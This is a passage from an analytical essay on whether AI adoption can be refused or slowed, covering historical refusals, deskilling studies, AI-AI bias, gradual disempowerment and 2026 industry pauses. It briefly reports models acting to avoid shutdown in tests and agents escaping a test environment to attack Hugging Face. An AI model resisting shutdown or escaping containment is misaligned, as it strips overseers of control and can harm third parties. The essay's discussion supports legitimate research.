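| American reactors | Billions in unfinished plants | Coal, gas | Weak | Easy | Several makers, many utilities |
| German reactors | 17 working plants | Coal, gas, renewables, imports | Weak to moderate | Easy | Four operators |
| CFCs | Equipment in millions of homes | New gases | Limited by trade rules | Possible from air samples | Few companies |
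| Amish restrictions | Little | Horses, batteries, rides | Economic only | Easy for neighbours | Many, all outside the group |

Sunk investment predicts these results poorly. Germany closed working nuclear plants, and Shoreham never opened even though $6 billion had been spent on it. Investment did affect the terms of refusal, since Germany compensated the operators and the Montreal Protocol didn't require people to replace their old refrigerators. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent a new technology much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading. The supersonic airliner fits this claim, but regulators also managed to stop the spread of CFCs, which were already in wide use.

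Every group had some substitute, but the quality varied. Germany's replacement was partly coal, which was more expensive and more harmful to health by the estimates above, and a horse is much slower than a car. A substitute can therefore be worse than the technology people give up, as long as they find it tolerable.

The evidence on rivalry fits the predictions best. In each case rivals exerted little military pressure while the refusal lasted, and when pressure reached Japan, the government gave way. But in most of the cases, violations were also easy to see and there were few producers. Since the favourable conditions occur together, the comparison can't show how much each one contributed.

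Failed attempts at restraint help to show which conditions matter. In 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning them. The convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. There were few states to control, but rivalry was intense and cheating was easy to hide. Maas adds that restraint has been easier when a project had one institutional owner, a long and uncertain path to results, and no profitable uses along the way. Boeing's supersonic airliner met all three conditions.

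### Is refusal only local or temporary?

A determinist can reply that refusals don't last, or that other people use the technology anyway. Japan's restraint did end as soon as a stronger power arrived, and France still gets most of its electricity from reactors, although Germany has closed its own. But the Amish have kept their restrictions for over a century, which shows that people inside a modern economy can refuse technologies. Their example doesn't show that a whole country could live as they do, because the Amish rely on outsiders to drive and defend them.

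The ban on CFCs is the best answer to both halves. All countries accepted it, and rich countries have kept to it for about thirty years. But Barnett and colleagues already allow that people can restrain a technology that has good substitutes, and people gave up CFCs without giving up refrigeration. The ban therefore shows that governments can eliminate a particular technology, but not that they can make people do without what it provides.

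Germany's closure of its reactors is harder for Barnett and his co-authors to explain. If coal counts as a good substitute despite the deaths it causes, so does almost anything people are willing to accept, and the exception for technologies with good substitutes would cover every successful refusal. If coal does not count, Germany has given up a valuable technology without a good replacement. Barnett and his co-authors could still say that Germany will eventually build reactors again, but they would have to say by when.

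Some determinists might exclude Japan because it was not yet an industrial society. In *No True Scotland*, Maas objects that people often have no consistent rule for deciding which societies count. If they count only those that developed certain technologies, they will find that all civilisations developed them. Heilbroner had a better reason for his restriction. He thought that market competition under capitalism pushes technical change in a more regular direction. On that view, Japan is weak evidence about modern firms, but Germany and the Montreal Protocol are still relevant.

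A temporary or local refusal can also achieve what people wanted from it. Japan's restraint lasted for about ten generations, most of whom lived without war. A town that keeps cars out of its centre makes the centre safer for children, even if every other town allows cars. Local refusal is much less useful when the harm crosses borders. If only one country had given up CFCs, it would still have lost ozone because of CFCs from its neighbours' refrigerators, so the Montreal Protocol needed almost every country to join.

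## Whether the use of AI makes itself hard to give up

When Germany closed its nuclear reactors, people could use electricity as before because other power stations supplied it. A firm that gives up AI may find it harder to carry on, because its staff may no longer be able to do the work the software did.

People who use AI may find it harder to stop if they lose the ability to do the work themselves. AI systems that sort job applications or recommend products may also favour people who use AI. And an AI system can talk to its users, which may affect whether they keep using it. The evidence for these three effects differs in kind and strength.

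### Doctors without the software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the camera's video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) examined how well doctors worked without this software once they had got used to it.

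Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopies in late 2021 and used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

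With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, about three percentage points more than they found without it in the same later months. But they had done at least as well before they had the software. If using AI caused the decline in their unassisted detection, it also created part of the apparent need for AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that one would first have to check whether the doctors in those trials had already been exposed to AI.

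Other changes could explain the Polish result. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each search took. The patients also differed between the two periods, although the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Much of the decline came from five female doctors, whose detection rate fell by 15 points, compared with 3 points for the 14 men. Zhou adds that the paper does not make clear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI.

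A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
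|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian design is closer to giving up AI altogether. But the less experienced doctors reached the last phase about 17 months after the first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

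In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI in medical diagnosis and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs. Nobody has established how large the harm is or how long it lasts.

A hospital can become dependent on AI even if its doctors keep all their skills. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez describes, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. If a hospital responded by employing correspondingly fewer radiologists and later wanted to return to the old method, the remaining staff would have to do nearly 80 per cent more readings. The hospital would need years to train enough new radiologists.

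### Pupils who never learned the skill

Pupils who use AI may have no earlier skills to fall back on, unlike experienced doctors who learned theirs before AI arrived. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish secondary school in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then sat an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints and was instructed not to give the answers.

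Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those with only books, but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Those with the hint-giving version scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same in the exam. Many users of the ordinary chatbot just asked for answers, and they did not realise that they had learned less.

The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment measured how well pupils learned new material, not whether they lost a skill they already had. The model used in the experiment also got about half the problems wrong. A better model might have given more useful explanations or made copying more tempting.

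Later work suggests that how students use AI matters more than whether they have it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and gave a random subset access to AI. Those with access did better on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and still did somewhat better a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. If the students chose how to use it, this difference may have arisen because keener students were more likely to use it as a tutor.

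Outside experiments, many students seem to choose the quicker way. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, examined 3.2 million interactions over ten years with ALEKS, a mathematics program sold by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require drawing on an interactive graph. After ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 26.9 per cent over eleven quarters. It fell by 31.3 per cent for high-school students and 9.0 per cent for middle-school pupils, and did not detectably change for ten-year-olds.

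Cosyn and Kurd-Misto conclude that students also learned less. If so, the loss could last longer than a doctor's lapse in concentration, because these students would have to learn the mathematics for the first time to do without AI. Schools could still prevent much of this loss by having students do more of their work under supervision.

### Delegating without checking

People who can check an AI system's work may stop doing so because checking takes time. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model of lock-in to this choice. The payoff from delegating is

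U = P(n) / C + r × n,

where n is the number of people who delegate, P(n) is the quality of the result, C is the effort it takes, and r is the benefit from each other person who works the same way. In Arthur's model the basic value of a technology stays fixed as it spreads. Here quality can fall once n passes some threshold, because undetected errors accumulate and people lose the ability to spot them.

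Suppose an office has 100 analysts. An analyst who checks everything takes three hours to write a report of quality 90, for a payoff of 90/3 = 30. One who accepts an AI draft takes two hours to produce a report of quality 80, for a payoff of 80/2 = 40, so analysts start to delegate. By the time all 100 do so, errors copied from one report to the next have reduced quality to 65, which alone would give a payoff of 65/2 = 32.5. But if r is 0.1, each analyst gets another 0.1 × 100 = 10, for a total of 42.5. This is higher than the original 30, even though the reports are worse.

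The analysts continue to work without checking because they benefit from working like everyone else. Without that benefit, they would return to checking once quality fell below 60, but because of it, an analyst would not return alone until quality fell below 40.

Hila describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if everyone checked. His equation does not imply this, and he introduces it through a separate table of payoffs. In the example, if all the analysts checked and got the same benefit from working alike, each would have a payoff of 40, so they would rather go on delegating. They have no reason to organise a return to checking, but the people who rely on their reports lose from the delegation, and clients could demand checking, which might end the lock-in. Hila expects audits and rules on disclosing sources to help, and thinks a minority of careful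 users may persist without them. He offers no data, so the size of r and the point at which quality begins to fall are unknown.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic sells Claude and produced the figure itself. The figure also does not measure how much of the work Claude did, since an engineer may spend a day deciding what a program should do and then have Claude write the code.

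The figure does not show that Anthropic's engineers could no longer write the code themselves. A more serious problem would be AI writing code faster than people could review it. Suppose a team can carefully read 5,000 lines a day and its AI system produces 20,000. The team can slow down, or it can let another AI system do the reviewing, much as faster looms led mill owners to look for faster ways of spinning. After a few years of relying on AI review, the team will have a large program that no employee has read. To repair it without AI, even engineers who were still excellent programmers would first have to work out what it does.

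### AI systems that choose AI-written text

Someone who avoids using AI may still have their work judged by it. In *AI–AI bias*, Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025) tested language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, on a task that many firms might give them. A model chose between two items of the same sort after reading a description of each, one written by a person and the other by a language model. GPT-4 chose the product with the description GPT-4 had written 89 per cent of the time, while human judges chose it 36 per cent of the time.

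The gap was smaller for scientific papers and films. GPT-4 chose the paper with the AI-written summary 78 per cent of the time, and people did so 61 per cent of the time. For films, the figures were 70 and 58 per cent. People also leaned towards the AI-written text in both cases, so some of it may just have been clearer. There were only 13 human judges, so the comparison is rough. The models also tended to pick whichever item came first, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

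In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang looked for the same bias in recruitment by simulating hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants whose CVs were written by the screening model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

If employers screen applications this way, a person who would rather write her own CV has a reason to use AI even if it doesn't make her a better employee. Once most applicants use it, few gain an advantage, but anyone who stops is at a disadvantage. This resembles the collective trap of the students on TikTok, except that the pressure comes from employers' software rather than friends.

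The trap is also easier to undo. Xu and colleagues more than halved the bias with simple changes, such as instructing the model to ignore where a text came from. Employers have a reason to make such changes, because a biased screen rejects good applicants. The evidence so far comes from simulations. Real employers may use a different model from the applicant's or have a person read the applications, and either would weaken the effect.

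### When the product can talk to its users

Insull needed salesmen to persuade Chicago's households to use more electricity, but an AI system could in principle influence whether its users want to keep it while working for them. Researchers have repeatedly found that language models can change people's opinions in conversation.

A model might make itself hard to give up without anyone intending it. Hila points out that developers earn more when people use their systems more, which gives them a reason to train models to sound confident and agreeable, whether or not the answers are reliable. A model could also have aims that it can pursue only while it is running. In some tests, models have acted to avoid being shut down or replaced. Testers usually designed these situations to see whether such behaviour was possible, and the results do not establish that models have stable goals or would act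 the same way in ordinary use. No public evidence shows that a model has kept itself in service by persuading the people about to withdraw it.

Users' attachment to an AI model has already delayed its removal. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warm manner. Users protested online, and some said they had lost a friend or a confidant. Within days OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers. In January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again and signed petitions, but OpenAI withdrew it on 13 February.

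So attachment delayed the withdrawal by about six months. The figure of 0.1 per cent probably understates how many people cared, because free users could not choose GPT-4o. Even that small share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users is a great many people, but their dependence did not force OpenAI to keep the model. The episode is weak evidence on whether people could give up AI altogether, since everyone who lost GPT-4o could move to a newer model the same day.

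People may form stronger attachments to future AI systems. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes an experiment in which children lived with robots designed to offer touch and warmth. The robots could not speak, but within days the children had bonded with them and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Jedlička also expects some people to react in the opposite way, because people often resist what they feel limits their freedom. A talkative system that urged its owner not to switch it off might make the owner more determined to do so.

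### Would people lose control gradually?

Jan Kulveit, one of Laurito's co-authors, and colleagues combined many of these pressures into one argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments serve ordinary people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI systems come to do most work better and more cheaply, a state can raise its revenue from a few AI companies and has less reason to fear a strike or a tax revolt.

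People could keep the right to vote and still lose influence. Companies that insisted on human managers would lose business to those that did not, and governments that protected human jobs would fear falling behind other countries. AI systems would produce more of the news, music and conversation that shape what people want. Each change would make the others harder to resist. People could end up unable to change course without any AI system having seized power or anyone having chosen the outcome.

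Jedlička objects that this account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. Both describe feedback that makes matters worse and hardly any that would slow the process down. He thinks people would interpret what was happening, form movements and fight back, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Events would also unfold differently in the European Union, China and the United States, because their laws and institutions differ. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology itself arrives.

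Jedlička is right that resistance belongs in any forecast, but the machine-breakers are an awkward example. The British government sent thousands of troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the mills kept their machines. Resistance can also produce supporters of the technology. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who would defend AI because their jobs depend on it, much as Insull's shareholders and customers had a stake in his companies.

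The American screenwriters' strike of 2023 is a better example. After 148 days the writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. The strike worked because the studios could not make new scripts without them. If a model had been able to write scripts that audiences liked as much, the studios could have waited longer.

This suggests that Kulveit and Jedlička may both be right about different periods. Resistance can change how employers and governments use AI while they still need people, but it loses that power if the need fades. Hughes proposed the same order of events for electric power systems. Kulveit and his co-authors consider revolt, but they expect AI-assisted police and surveillance to contain it. Whether they are right depends largely on how much work AI takes over before people organise, and Jedlička concedes that events could follow their account for a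 long time before any upheaval.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think there will be plenty of time to respond to AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Invention can be quick, but adoption depends on how fast people and organisations change their habits, rules and training. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to rearrange their buildings and work around small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They explicitly reject technological determinism and the idea that AI will decide its own future.

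Official figures are consistent with AI spreading fairly gradually. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's regular business survey had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate, more than half of American firms would be using AI in about five years. The survey counts a firm that occasionally drafts a letter with a chatbot the same way as one that depends on AI, so the share that would struggle to stop must be smaller than the share using it.

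Some early users have stopped without difficulty. Zhou reports that her unit at Stanford tried AI in colonoscopy for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1 per cent of patients with AI and 41.8 per cent without it, so the unit did not continue, though it is still discussing whether to use AI.

The comparison with electricity is imperfect because factories needed new wiring and motors, whereas most offices can use AI on computers they already own, and employees can start using it without asking anyone. A count of firms that have adopted AI may therefore miss much of its use. Slow adoption would not stop AI from becoming hard to give up. Electricity took about half a century to reach nearly all American homes, and hardly anyone could now do without it. But slow adoption would give people time to notice what they are losing and decide which skills and staff to keep.

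### Usefulness, habit and inability to stop

A firm may still be using AI in ten years because AI is useful, because its staff are in the habit of using it, or because the firm can no longer manage without it. Only in the last case has using AI made it hard to give up. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to observe what happens when people stop using AI and compare them with similar people who never started.

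| If people keep using AI because of | Their work soon after they stop | Their work months later | Compared with people who never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Slower or worse | Still slower or worse | About the same |
| Habit | Little changed, though they miss it | Little changed | About the same |
| Inability to stop | Much worse | Still worse, unless they retrain or hire | Worse |

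People may keep using AI because it is useful or out of habit, and continued use alone does little to show which. In 2025 METR, an American research group that tests AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, randomly choosing which ones they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, and most kept using it after the experiment. The tools dated from early 2025, so the result does not show how useful newer ones are, but it does show that people can be wrong about whether a tool helps them. Surveys are therefore a poor way to find out whether people use a tool because it helps or out of habit.

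A tool can also stay in use despite poor quality. Sánchez cites an AI system that American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hospitals had been using it without noticing how weak it was, so neither usefulness nor an inability to stop explains its continued use.

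A sudden interruption is more informative. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, and the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. This looks like a short disruption to their routines, though some may have recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT, since many Italians began using software to get round the block. The block also came when few programmers had used ChatGPT for more than a few months.

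A company could run a better test on itself by picking teams at random to work without AI for three months. It could compare their speed and errors with those of teams that kept AI, and with their own records from before they had it. If the teams without AI returned to their old level, they would have lost only the tool's benefit. If they stayed below it, they would also have lost an ability through using AI. The test would work only for tasks that had not changed in the meantime, and it would not measure pressures from outside the company. To measure those, researchers could send employers pairs of equally good job applications, one written with AI and one without, and count the interview invitations each received.

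## Investment, rivalry and the claim that AI cannot be slowed

The owners, lenders and suppliers of the companies that build AI have their own reasons to keep the industry growing, and a firm would learn little about those reasons by testing whether its staff could work without AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Much of the money pays for data centres, which hold the chips that train AI models and run them for customers.

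### What the companies could not get back

Hughes counted sunk capital as part of a system's momentum, but only some of this spending is sunk.

| Commitment | What a company could recover if it changed course |
|---|---|
| A finished training run | Nothing, apart from what the model earns |
| Chips | Part of the cost, through resale or other computing work |
| Buildings and grid connections | More, if another firm wants a data centre there |
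| Long contracts for power or computing | Little, unless it can resell what it has agreed to buy |
| Planned spending without a contract | All of it |

Chips also age quickly. Suppose a company spends $60 billion on chips that stay useful for five years and $40 billion on buildings that last for 20. If both lose value evenly and the company buys nothing more, after five years the chips will be worth nothing and the buildings will be worth $30 billion. Insull's turbines could run for decades, but an AI company must decide every few years whether to replace most of what it bought.

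*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites an argument by Bareis and Katzenbach that national visions of AI create a "lock-in" in which investments must earn returns and promises must be kept. The financial pressure comes from payments that are still due. Money already spent is no reason to continue, since it is gone either way. A company that has borrowed to build a data centre does need a return, but it can earn one by running its existing models for customers, without training more powerful models.

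A slowdown at the frontier would therefore affect firms differently. UA.News' article on proposals to slow AI, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, rejects the idea that the industry should slow down. Fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company. The article also quotes Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who thinks a slowdown would suit AI companies because each new model costs far more than the last.

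### Winner's patterns in the AI industry

The contracts are large enough to fit Winner's first pattern, in which an organisation escapes the market by securing its supplies. Microsoft's agreement to buy the electricity from Three Mile Island runs for 20 years, and in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. But such contracts do not free AI companies from their customers, who can often switch to a rival's model without replacing any equipment. They also leave model developers dependent on their suppliers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, cites research which found that almost every AI start-up and laboratory relies on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing.

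AI companies also try to influence the politicians who regulate them, though they do not all want the same rules. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors.

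A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public in October 2026 and gave the company's critics new grounds for criticism. According to UA.News, a leading lobbyist for the company then promised changes, including to the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that companies capture regulators this way. He argues that they do it slowly and mostly in private, and that business loses power over an issue as the public begins to care about it, a view consistent with Anthropic's promise to change the bill after it became public.

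AI companies' search for uses looks different from NASA's after the Moon landings, because the companies have not finished their original task. They raise money for a general-purpose technology and describe many of its uses in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in 2023 that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that existing systems could not. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the United States. Nobody has asked AI companies to do most of the work in that market. But Karpf also notes that Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, so many customers were already paying for what its models could do.

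Microsoft promoted demand for AI by adding its assistant, Copilot, to its Microsoft 365 office software and raising the price. In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers by not telling them that they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. Some of those customers would have counted as paying users of AI without having chosen it. In an earlier parallel, MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the electric motor in household refrigerators to the power industry's influence over consumers, not to any inevitable victory over gas. However, ChatGPT gained tens of millions of users within weeks of its launch in 2022 with hardly any advertising.

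Appeals to a rival are the easiest of the patterns to find. At one of the Senate hearings that Leach studied, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, spoke of preserving the American lead in AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues against stopping partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Amodei has an interest in the answer as Anthropic's chief executive, but the rivalry is real. Outsiders can check part of the claim, because Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download and test. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is so far behind that the West could slow down without losing its lead. People can therefore cite the same rival for or against a slowdown, depending on how close they think it is.

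The shortage of electricity is real too, but much of it comes from the industry's own plans. In a 2024 auction run by PJM, which manages the grid in all or part of 13 American states, the price of keeping power stations available rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day. The market's independent monitor named data centres as the main cause. The AI industry resembles the power companies that advertised appliances while warning of an energy crisis. New power stations would relieve the shortage, but so would building fewer data centres or having them use less electricity in the busiest hours.

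### Is there only one way up the technology tree?

Barnett and colleagues apply their argument about the fixed order of inventions to AI. They picture that order as a tree that people discover rather than design, and think that somebody takes each step soon after it becomes possible. The computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, by their estimate, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

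They accept that people can refuse a technology that has good substitutes, as nuclear power does, so they consider nuclear weapons a better test. Nuclear weapons have no equally powerful substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. From this and similar cases they conclude that bans fail when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They argue that AI could in principle do any task, so a country without it would fall far behind.

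Finally, Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems that replace workers to outcompete tools that assist them, because tools still need people to use them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, for example, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues think the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for someone else to do it.

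Nuclear weapons support this argument less than Barnett and colleagues think. Only nine countries have them, although many more could build them, and governments abandoned most of the programmes that Maas counted. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Barnett and colleagues could reply that some of the countries that held back rely on American protection instead, and that none of the great powers has disarmed. This suggests that rivals struggle to eliminate such a weapon but can keep most countries from having it. If AI followed the same pattern, a few governments might control the most powerful systems, and much would still depend on their choices.

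Their other examples concern different kinds of control. Catholic monarchs mostly tried to control what printers published rather than abolish printing. Francis I of France did forbid all printing in January 1535, but he suspended the ban within weeks. Britain banned the export of textile machinery because it wanted to keep the machines' benefits for itself, so the smuggling shows that secrets are hard to keep, but not that every country had to adopt the machines. The Ottoman Empire would be a better test of refusal, because Muslims there printed hardly any books in Arabic script before the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about how much official restriction and weak demand each contributed to that delay.

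The failure of American controls on encryption in the 1990s looks like the most relevant precedent, because both encryption and AI are software. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy it, and a government would struggle to recall it. Training the next frontier model is harder to hide, because it takes a large data centre and advanced chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. The ban on CFCs was easier to enforce because there were few producers and they were visible. The same conditions would help with AI, at least until cheaper methods let many more people train frontier models.

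Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as an apparent exception, but say it would take decades or centuries to give a competitive advantage. With that exception and the one for technologies with substitutes, their rule covers only unique technologies that give an advantage quickly. This narrower rule is more plausible, but few historical cases are left to test it. Barnett and colleagues also accept that people may be able to delay or regulate even these technologies, so their case for hurrying depends on their separate claim that full automation would be good. Someone who thinks safeguards need time could accept their whole account of history and still want to slow down.

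### The genie at the Senate

Leach examined about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it.

Dally told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image at another hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers. Leach also noticed that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable while warning that strict rules might hold it back.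 Both claims could be true if rules in one country merely moved the work to another, but witnesses would have to show that this would happen.

The study is good evidence that these arguments were circulating, but weaker evidence that senators got them from industry. One person coded the testimony and chose representative examples, without counting how often each idea appeared. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get the metaphor from Dally's testimony. Leach also goes too far in saying that Blumenthal and Altman were unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies. Altman proposed at the first hearing that the government license powerful models. Blumenthal thought a pause would not happen, but he still thought Congress could act. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a licensing plan, which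 Congress had not passed when the hearings ended.

### Can a belief in inevitability make itself true?

The claim that AI is coming anyway has helped to persuade people to build it. Anthropic, as quoted in Lawfare, says it develops a technology it considers potentially dangerous because, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have companies focused on safety at the frontier. Each company that reasons this way adds to the competition the others cite. The belief may have been correct when the first company acted on it, but later companies cannot treat the resulting race as independent evidence for it.

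The belief that AI cannot be slowed can affect whether companies race, depending on what they want. Suppose two companies each gain 10 if both go slowly and 4 if both race, while a company that goes slowly alone gains nothing. If racing against a slow rival is worth 7, each prefers to go slowly as long as it expects the other to, so a general belief that nobody will slow down is enough to cause a race. If racing against a slow rival is worth 12, each races whatever it expects the other to do, and only an enforced agreement can stop them. People who call the race inevitable often assume the second case without showing that it applies.

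Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts: one from a research institute that fears human extinction, one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, and one from an institute that studies AI's present harms. They conclude that all three camps treat the course of AI as fixed, and that this narrows the policies governments consider. Two of the texts fit this conclusion less well, because the institute that fears extinction wants an "off switch" and an international halt, and the institute that studies present harms says that people may refuse harmful systems altogether.

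Determinist language does not necessarily make people passive. Technology and Society cites an October 2025 video by Senator Bernie Sanders, about AI wiping out the working class, as an example of technological determinism. Two months later, Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it rewrote its policy so that, as Semafor reported, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As competition theory predicts, the original rule lasted only until the company thought that following it might soon mean losing its position.

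OpenAI slowed model development in July, after its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) notes that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI wrote that the new security had "incurred great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored.

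On 12 September Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was starting to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack could have been far worse with more capable agents. The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an employees' letter with a similar title. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

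Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The endorsements committed them to little. Altman promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he also said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold the results from the public.

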